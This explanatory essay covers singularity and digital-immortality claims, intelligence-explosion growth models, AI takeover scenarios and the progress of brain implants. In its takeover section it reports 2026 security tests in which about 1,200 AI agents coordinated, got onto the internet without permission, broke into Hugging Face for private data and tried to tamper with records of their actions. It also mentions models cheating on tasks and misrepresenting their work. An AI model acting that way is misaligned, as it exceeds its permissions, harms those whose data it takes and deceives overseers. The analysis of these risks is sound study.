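# The Technological Singularity and Digital Immortality as a Basis for Long-Run Planning

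## What the singularity and digital immortality claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes faster than people can predict or control, usually because of greater-than-human intelligence. Digital immortality is the indefinite survival of a person as a running computer program. Neither idea depends on the other, but some people who expect a singularity hope it will let them outlive their bodies. They reason that anything able to build a mind better than a human one could probably copy a human one too.

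Most people who hold both hopes are transhumanists, who believe that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. *The desire to upload* (Villegas, 2023), a theology dissertation, distinguishes three routes to longer life: slowing the effects of ageing (biological), replacing the body with machinery (cybernetic) and reproducing the mind in a computer (digital). Some transhumanists don't mean "immortality" literally. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Villegas cites, regards the word as mostly hyperbole for "radical life-extension", and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey says that repairing the damage of ageing would not abolish death. Others do mean it literally, including Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for immortality as a transhumanist candidate for US president.

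### What people mean by "singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann brought the word into discussions of technology. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before.

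The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", with each generation speeding up the next. Good thought people would then never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument does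 not depend on the date. Its weaker point is that the premises guarantee only that the first machine can make one successor better than anything people would have made. Good's definition does not establish whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was more interested in how the runaway would limit foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." AI was only one of the routes. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might join people and computers so closely that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge expected a change comparable to the rise of humans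 among the other animals, and thought people could not model beforehand what would follow it. Science-fiction writers had already found that their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe, and that the distance to that point kept shrinking. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge made the claim more mildly, saying that what lies beyond the transition is "less knowable/predictable" than what came before, that nothing in it has to become infinite, and that the transition is "not at all a sure thing".

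The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his account of the singularity on technological trends. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which rapid, profound technological change transforms human life irreversibly. Under what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, each technology helps people build the next, so progress grows exponentially. The growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil also promises that people will be able to live as long as they want, "a subtly different statement from saying we will live forever". *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) instead defines the singularity as the merger of people with technology, in which they extend their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud", and dates it to around 2045. The book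 is optimistic but warns that mishandling the transition would put human survival in question.

The word "singularity" covers accelerating technological change, a point beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". He found a modest and a strong version of each. The modest versions, which support one another, are that change feeds on itself, that minds smarter than ours will make the future strange, and that a mind that can improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it further.

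The strong versions of the singularity claims contradict one another. Strong accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. Strong unpredictability holds that nobody can foresee anything after smarter-than-human minds appear. In a strong intelligence explosion, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress runs at the speed of transistors and hits physical limits. Extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 therefore contradicts the other two claims. A planner could base a schedule on Kurzweil's dates, but combining them with Vinge's claim of unpredictability leaves no coherent forecast to plan on.

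The strong claim that no one can predict what happens after the singularity is probably overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. But a club player who could not predict any of those moves could still predict losing. A planner can likewise know something about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and often needs to know only the outcome.

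Writers have not used these senses consistently. *Models of singularity* (2011), a survey by Anders Sandberg, lists even more of them, with separate entries for technology that improves itself and for the mere emergence of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events. Current usage is even looser. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred "the foothills of the singularity". In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts answered no because AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

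That answer judges Altman by Good's sense of the word. Someone could accept it and still think that change had begun to happen too fast for anyone to forecast, which is closer to what Vinge meant. The answer also covers only the systems of mid-2026, and people are working to make it obsolete. Axios reported that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving with several colleagues to found a company that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it.

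### Surviving as software

Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was twenty-two, and Kurzweil spent some time afterwards treating bringing back the dead as an engineering problem. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his conclusion: "A person is a mind file." On this view, a person is a program, death destroys the only copy, and the remedy is a backup. Kurzweil calls the underlying theory patternism. He argues that the matter in a body changes all the time, so what makes someone the same person must be the pattern, not the matter.

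Villegas uses "digital immortality" for three different things. The weak form is a chatbot with prepared responses, which nobody would think conscious. The mimetic form copies the person perfectly but does not go on developing. The strong form has the person's full consciousness and continues to change as a living person does. Only the strong form would let a dying person survive in the ordinary sense. Villegas notes that some forms are already feasible, and a reader who has the strong form in mind could easily take more comfort from that than it warrants.

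*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. It defines an emulation as a model that matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something that sounds right. A true emulation of the diarist's brain would reach the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. More training on the same text would not help much, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain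 that wrote it.

Whole brain emulation means emulating an entire brain from measurements of its structure and activity. An upload is an emulation meant to carry on a particular person's memories, character and life. A laboratory could succeed at whole brain emulation without making an upload that anyone would accept as the surviving person, for two reasons. First, matching the causal dynamics "at a chosen level" leaves open which level is enough, and neuroscientists do not yet know whether they must model every neuron or go down to individual molecules. Second, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a faithful emulation, because a model can have the right kind of inner workings and still predict the biological brain badly. Their survey does not address consciousness or the preservation of personality.

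### Three scenarios

**AI takes control.** An AI takeover is a sudden or gradual transfer of effective control over society from humans to AI systems. Good's condition that the machine be docile implied that it might not be. Vinge thought the machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. This scenario requires very capable AI and a failure to control it, but not brain scans, implants or machine consciousness.

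**People merge with machines.** Living people would add computing power to their own minds, either through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) or by working ever more closely with ordinary computers. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and guessed that it would be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human. People would keep their biological brains, at least at first, and would remain mortal for as long as they depended on them.

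Digital immortality is the claim that a person could continue as software if someone scanned their brain, built an emulation from the scan and ran it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, reporting on Kurzweil's 2005 book, described people who might abandon their bodies and continue "indefinitely in a nonbiological form". With existing techniques, the scan would have to come after death, because mapping a brain's wiring in full detail requires chemically fixing the tissue and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

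These can happen together or in sequence. A person might add artificial parts to a mind until the biological part hardly mattered, and so go from merger to existing as software without any single decisive step. Vinge hoped that amplified researchers could keep up with events near the runaway, in which case merger might help prevent a takeover. An AI that had taken control might offer people uploading, or might see no reason to. But a takeover does not imply merger or uploading. AI systems could run the world while every human remained as mortal as before, so even good evidence that AI is advancing quickly is not evidence that anybody will survive as a program.

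### The six claims behind digital immortality

For a particular person to expect digital immortality, all of the following have to be true:

1. Technology advances far enough.
2. Someone builds a technique for copying or extending a mind.
3. The technique arrives in time for the person, or a preserved brain bridges the gap.
4. The result is conscious.
5. The result is the same person.
6. It keeps running on acceptable terms.

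Each claim presupposes the ones above it, so the probability that all of them are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Someone who gave every claim an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would arrive at about 26% for digital immortality. Estimating the claims as if they were unrelated and then multiplying would probably give too low a figure, because a superintelligent AI would make a copying technique more likely and also bring it sooner. But the same AI might threaten the last claim if it controlled the computers on which the copies ran.

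They are also different kinds of claim. The first three are forecasts, and the answer to the third depends on a person's age. The fourth and fifth are largely philosophical, because people could agree on every measurement from a perfect scanner and still disagree about whether the upload felt anything or was the person who had died. The sixth can never be settled permanently, because someone has to keep paying for the hardware and someone has the power to switch off, copy or alter the upload.

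### Using a vision in a plan

A person can reject digital immortality as a forecast and still include it in a plan. There are three ways to use it, which require different amounts of evidence.

A planning assumption is an outcome that a plan treats as certain. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that babies born then would be just graduating from college when the singularity happens. Parents who relied on this forecast to decide that their child would never need a pension would be using the singularity as a planning assumption. If the singularity never happened, or happened later than forecast, the child could be left without a pension they need. Using the singularity this way therefore requires strong evidence both that it will happen and when.

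A contingency is an outcome that a plan prepares for without expecting it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people should take human-level AI seriously even if it comes much later than the companies building it say. He said that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic, "we'd put some time into planning for it". An event that would be so large and has a non-negligible chance of happening justifies some preparation, but not rearranging everything else around it.

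Brain emulation is the aim of a small research field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The reasons they report for pursuing it include understanding how circuits of neurons produce memory and decisions, and testing treatments for neurological illness faster than clinical trials allow. Emulating a mouse brain, or part of one, could bring these gains, so the aim can be reasonable even if no human upload ever runs, provided the work along the way is worth its cost.

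One planner can treat the vision in more than one of these ways. Villegas records that in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave nearly $2 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports work on extending life, and a similar sum to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With the first gift he was pursuing an aim, while the second looks more like a contingency plan in case AI arrives and does not do what people want.

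## AI that improves itself, and how humans could lose control

Buterin's gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was a sensible precaution only if AI could plausibly slip out of human control. The usual reason for thinking so is Good's intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers has set out premise by premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which would be at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

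1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone can accept the argument and still reject Kurzweil's dates. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, because people might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might decide against building its successor.

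### The three premises and their critics

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some kind of artificial system, which could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle had argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

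The extension premise depends on whether people first build AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning, which today's AI companies use, is extendible. Biological reproduction is not, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because past a certain point improving an emulation only makes it more accurate. It would be an odd coincidence if evolution had happened to reach the limit of intelligence with humans, though a critic could still hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling.

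Most of the dispute is about amplification. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some proportion, and better at designing AI by the same proportion. It can then build a successor that exceeds it by the same proportion, and so on up to superintelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is always better, in at least the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21%, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

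Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that nobody disputes that returns can be high at the start. The argument also shifts from intelligence to design ability, though plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. The Turing example shows that proportionality can hold in one case, but an intelligence explosion needs it to hold for many generations in a row.

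Thorstad argues that anyone who expects intelligence to keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence, because rapid growth often flattens out. In one well-known model, fitted in 1960, world population reaches infinity by 2026. Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect a slowdown, mainly that good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they needed vastly more people and money to do it because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

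Bottlenecks and physical limits are further obstacles to rapid self-improvement. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, which leaves little room to shrink them. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs to it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, researchers applied exponentially more computing power and got roughly linear gains in performance.

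That last point is weaker than it looks, because whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a computer whose rating rises in a straight line is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale, and Chalmers had already conceded something similar about any measure of intelligence. The drug and transistor figures do not have this weakness, and anyone who expects an explosion has to explain what would overcome the trends they show.

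### A model of the race between researchers and harder ideas

Defenders of the explosion mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. Their answer is that the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. Economists have a standard equation for weighing one against the other. Let A be the level of software, measured for instance by how efficiently it uses computing power, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

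dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. At lower values, they make less than twice the progress because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, each year brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, as Thorstad argues.

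Full automation of research changes E. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. Putting that into the equation gives a growth rate of

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, holds steady if they are equal, and fades if β is larger.

If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.2, about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and the infinite series sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. The table uses the same six-month start with other values of λ − β.

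| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.76 times | 24 months |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 35 months |
| 0 | the same | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 121 months |

A thousandfold improvement takes under three years at 0.2 and about ten years at −0.2, so modest errors in either exponent change the outcome greatly. The model also predicts infinitely good software in month 46. Ord treats a date like that as a sign that the model must stop describing reality some time before it.

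The model also assumes that AI researchers can replace human ones. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Tom Davidson and a co-author, one reader objected that a thousand copies of one model are not equivalent to a thousand researchers, because they share the same blind spots. The co-author responded with a thought experiment in which a company copies a talented engineer called Ava. The copies could retrain and think of new ideas, while a company that hired a thousand different people would soon run out of good people to hire. The reader replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be prone to groupthink. Both have a point, and nobody has settled how much less a group of near-identical researchers would achieve than a diverse one.

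### What the equation leaves out

Computing power for experiments is the largest omission, since the number of chips stays roughly fixed in a software-only explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily extra research labour can replace extra computing power. If it replaces it poorly, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. A software-only explosion would then require progress to feed on itself so strongly that it would take off even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. Their attempt to measure the substitution was inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the tasks that only people can do. In its model, the growth of research capacity depends on the slower of two rates, the growth in effective computing power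 and the easing of the human bottleneck as the share of human-only tasks shrinks.

Another missing factor is the length of each round of AI improvement, which Ord calls the generation time. Each round must finish before its gains can contribute to the next. Ord proves that a curve can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. If rounds have a minimum length, no amount of improvement per round can produce such a curve. Large training runs can now take three months or more. In the worked example, the sixth doubling, about two years in, would take three months, and later ones would have to be faster.

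Ord therefore thinks an explosion would probably have phases. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle into a fast but steady exponential once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and then flatten as AI approached some ceiling. The available training data or the design of neural networks might set that ceiling far below the limits of intelligence itself. Such growth has no mathematical singularity, but it could still take AI far past human ability, so ruling out a singularity does little to rule out the danger. *Rebooting the singularity* makes a similar point, distinguishing a weak hypothesis from a strong one and arguing that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

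### The evidence in late 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) combine estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down.

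The estimates are very uncertain. Acceleration requires λ ÷ β to be above 1. The central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since economists normally cap it at 1 to allow for duplicated work. The likely cause, which Chan and colleagues name, is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. If so, the true ratio would be lower in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. It could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. *Rebooting the singularity* also made two careless mistakes in copying the figures it cited, as its co-author conceded. One was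 a misplaced decimal point that turned 0.82 into 0.082.

More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also estimated that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The code figure is a poor measure of research automation, because writing code is only part of research. The 26% estimate measures it more directly, but relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners who assume slow progress should revise that assumption if AI substantially automates more than half of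 AI research. Anthropic's August estimate is about half that threshold.

METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Chan and colleagues report from METR's figures that horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a human expert several months. This extrapolates well beyond the data. In August 2026 Ord noted that METR's tasks ran only up to 16 hours of human work, so the test could not measure longer horizons.

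Thorstad had challenged believers to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that was growing exponentially. METR's measure is a fair candidate, but it leaves two gaps. First, AI companies were also increasing their computing power exponentially, so the trend does not show that AI could keep improving at that pace with fixed computing power. Second, Ord points out that a time horizon works like an engineer's "mean time between failures". An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples.

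Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to testing for a runaway. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. That averages about 9% a point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, and the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. On this calculation there was no runaway by mid-2026. But the effect was growing over that period, so the most recent points probably raised productivity more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are likely approaching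 it.

Thorstad's critique holds up only in part. Everyone's models now include diminishing returns and bottlenecks, and these may still outweigh the feedback loop of AI improving itself. But sceptics can no longer treat that loop as speculation, since companies are measuring parts of it and the numbers are rising.

### Sudden takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers or the public want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that such a system could take over. Their argument adds two claims to the intelligence explosion. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a superintelligence need not be kind or wise. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as resources and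 not being switched off. If one system pulled far ahead within days or months, it could gain an advantage that no rival could undo, and then use it to impose its goals. Ord warns that if AI research is automated, a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the successors it helps build, and Chan and colleagues raise the same danger.

During security tests in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents from their own security testing that year. In ordinary use, models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations have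 become harder to oversee.

These incidents show that large groups of agents can act together outside their instructions and try to hide it. They do not show that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power, since the agents were doing hacking tests when they started hacking. They also do not show that the agents could hold on to power against people trying to stop them.

Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, rivals and governments would have time to notice and respond, and that a system with ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and persuasion, would struggle to end humanity when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not. This is a good reply to predictions of extinction, but a weaker one to predictions that humans will lose effective control, which could happen with everyone still alive. The argument about time is the stronger one, because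 most of what people could do about a misaligned system depends on finding the problem before the system is too capable to correct. An acceleration in AI research would undermine that argument, even if progress never became infinitely fast.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. Governments, armies and companies have always needed many people to work, fight, pay taxes and carry out orders, and that need gives ordinary people leverage. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, institutions can function without most people's cooperation. Thorstad is sceptical about the explosion, but he writes that if runaway growth did occur, a few technology companies could come to control most of the economy, and workers competing with machines might not be able to demand even subsistence wages. People would also lose the expertise to check what the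 machines were doing. This may happen early in AI research, because the people who hand over the work are the ones who would need to understand it.

People would have no obvious moment to object. Each handover of control to AI could make sense for the organisation making it, and refusing could mean losing business or a war to a rival that accepted.

The evidence is limited. Staff at AI companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding, but the change is much smaller elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The survey covers a period before the most capable models, so it is a poor guide to the next three years, but it shows how slowly organisations change.

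The best objection is that a job that can be automated does not have to be. Slow adoption, regulation and public preference can keep people in roles that machines could fill, and voters and property owners have sources of power besides their labour. Political resistance is already slowing the industry, with local opposition leading to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. How reassuring this is depends on whether people use their leverage while they still have it, because laws that protect people are easier to repeal once nobody needs their cooperation.

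### A small group seizing power with AI

Even perfectly obedient AI could end most people's control over society if it obeyed the wrong people. Coups and dictatorships need many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials sometimes refuse. A leader who could run the security services and the administration with AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues also worry that people with secret or privileged access to the best systems might use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, and that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to capture institutions before the rules caught up.

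Nobody has done this yet, so the case depends on the mechanism and on who has access to what. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, often with little outside visibility. An analysis from May 2026 that Chan and colleagues cite put the best openly available models about four months behind the best closed ones. If AI spreads that quickly, any group would struggle to keep a monopoly, but a four-month lead would matter more during an explosion. In the worked example with λ − β = 0.2, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as that of a rival four months behind when the rival is starting out, and about 4.4 times as good after ten doublings.

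The best reasons to doubt this scenario are probably the spread of AI and the chance that it will help defence as much as attack. Both reasons are stronger if progress is steady. A planner who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore worry less about any one actor gaining a decisive lead, but should still worry about a government that already has power and uses AI so that it no longer needs anyone's consent.

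### What this does for digital immortality

Of the six claims behind digital immortality, the loss of human control involves only claim 1, that technology advances far enough, and only partly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models how fast technology in general would advance if AI research effort matched the human total and kept growing. On one set of assumptions, a decade would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress at today's rate. But that result depends on how much progress additional research effort produces. If technology instead grows with the logarithm of research effort, the case for even a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

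Runaway progress in AI research might also stay narrow. Chalmers lists as a separate obstacle that the ability that improves itself may not be correlated with other abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely to come first in work that computers can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. Biology depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world, and AI's contribution to brain emulation would depend on laboratory work on real brains. So lengthening time horizons are much better evidence that AI can help build AI than that anyone will be able to scan a person.

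A takeover does not depend on the other five claims. Someone could also one day live on as software without an intelligence explosion ever having happened, because, by Chalmers's account, emulating a brain would not by itself lead to AI+.

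## Merging people with machines

Some people who expect AI to surpass humans hope to keep up by merging with it, whether through Vinge's intelligence amplification or the cloud-connected brains that Kurzweil expects. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, complains that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and wants a fast link that would make people "symbiotic with AI" (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*).

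Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that "the merge has already started", pointing to phones, social media and search engines. In January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million, according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). The company hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without putting anything into brain tissue.

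### How an implant works

Today's implants mostly read signals from the brain, in four steps:

1. A surgeon places electrodes in or near the brain. For Neuralink's device, as the journalist Vance, in *The Merge*, describes it, the surgeon removes a circle of skull and a robot sews fine threads into the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement. Neuralink's rival Synchron passes a mesh tube up through the jugular vein and leaves it in a blood vessel over the same area.
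2. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another. A chip counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second.
3. A program called a decoder turns the counts into a guess about what the person is trying to do. To train it, researchers ask a paralysed person to attempt known movements, and the program learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempts. In a simple decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is a weighted sum of firing rates, with positive weights for neurons that fire faster when the person tries to move right.
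4. A computer moves the cursor, types the letter or speaks the word. The user sees or hears the result and adjusts.

Sending signals into the brain is much harder than reading them. Users can see a decoder's mistakes and correct them, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to produce a particular thought, and an electrode stimulates whatever cells lie near it. Simple signals do work. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) cites a trial in which artificial touch sensations improved a person's control of a robotic arm, as well as devices that treat epilepsy by stimulating the brain in response to its own activity.

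For decades, companies put electrode arrays into the eyes of blind people to restore their sight, with poor results. Zheng and Meister write that all the patients remain legally blind, and that the major companies have gone out of business and left dead hardware in their patients' eyes. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists its human vision trial as "upcoming". So far the company has put its visual implant into a blind cat.

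### Results so far

The best evidence comes from published trials. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech implant independently every day for two years and could work full time. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words per minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6% of words wrong.

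BrainGate, a network of academic trials, has the longest record. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) describes its researchers' review of 20 implants in 14 people over two decades. Some implants still picked up neurons after 7.3 years. On average, only 35.6% of electrodes detected individual neurons, but that share fell by just seven percentage points over the recording period. Three of the 20 implants lost much of their signal within a year. An earlier safety report on 14 participants counted 68 device-related problems, mostly skin irritation around the connector on the head, and six serious events linked to the device or the surgery. None required surgeons to remove an implant. The BrainGate team reviewed its own trials and had no comparison group.

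Companies' own statements are weaker evidence. Neuralink announced 21 participants in January 2026 and "30+" in November. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events and that several users have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15% of the first patient Noland Arbaugh's electrodes still worked after threads slipped out of his brain. Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

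Synchron has put the first version of its brain implant into ten people. In November 2026 it confirmed that it had paused trials of the second version because of a faulty lead (Infobae, *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral*, 2026). Another company, Paradromics, advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that figure is a preclinical benchmark of the device's capacity, and no person has communicated at that rate.

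Bits per second can mean different things, so the table converts both typing and speaking speeds using five characters per word and one bit per character, which is roughly the information content of English.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted handwriting (published trial) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted finger movements (published trial) | 22 | 1.8 |
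| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink's figure) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech (published trial) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
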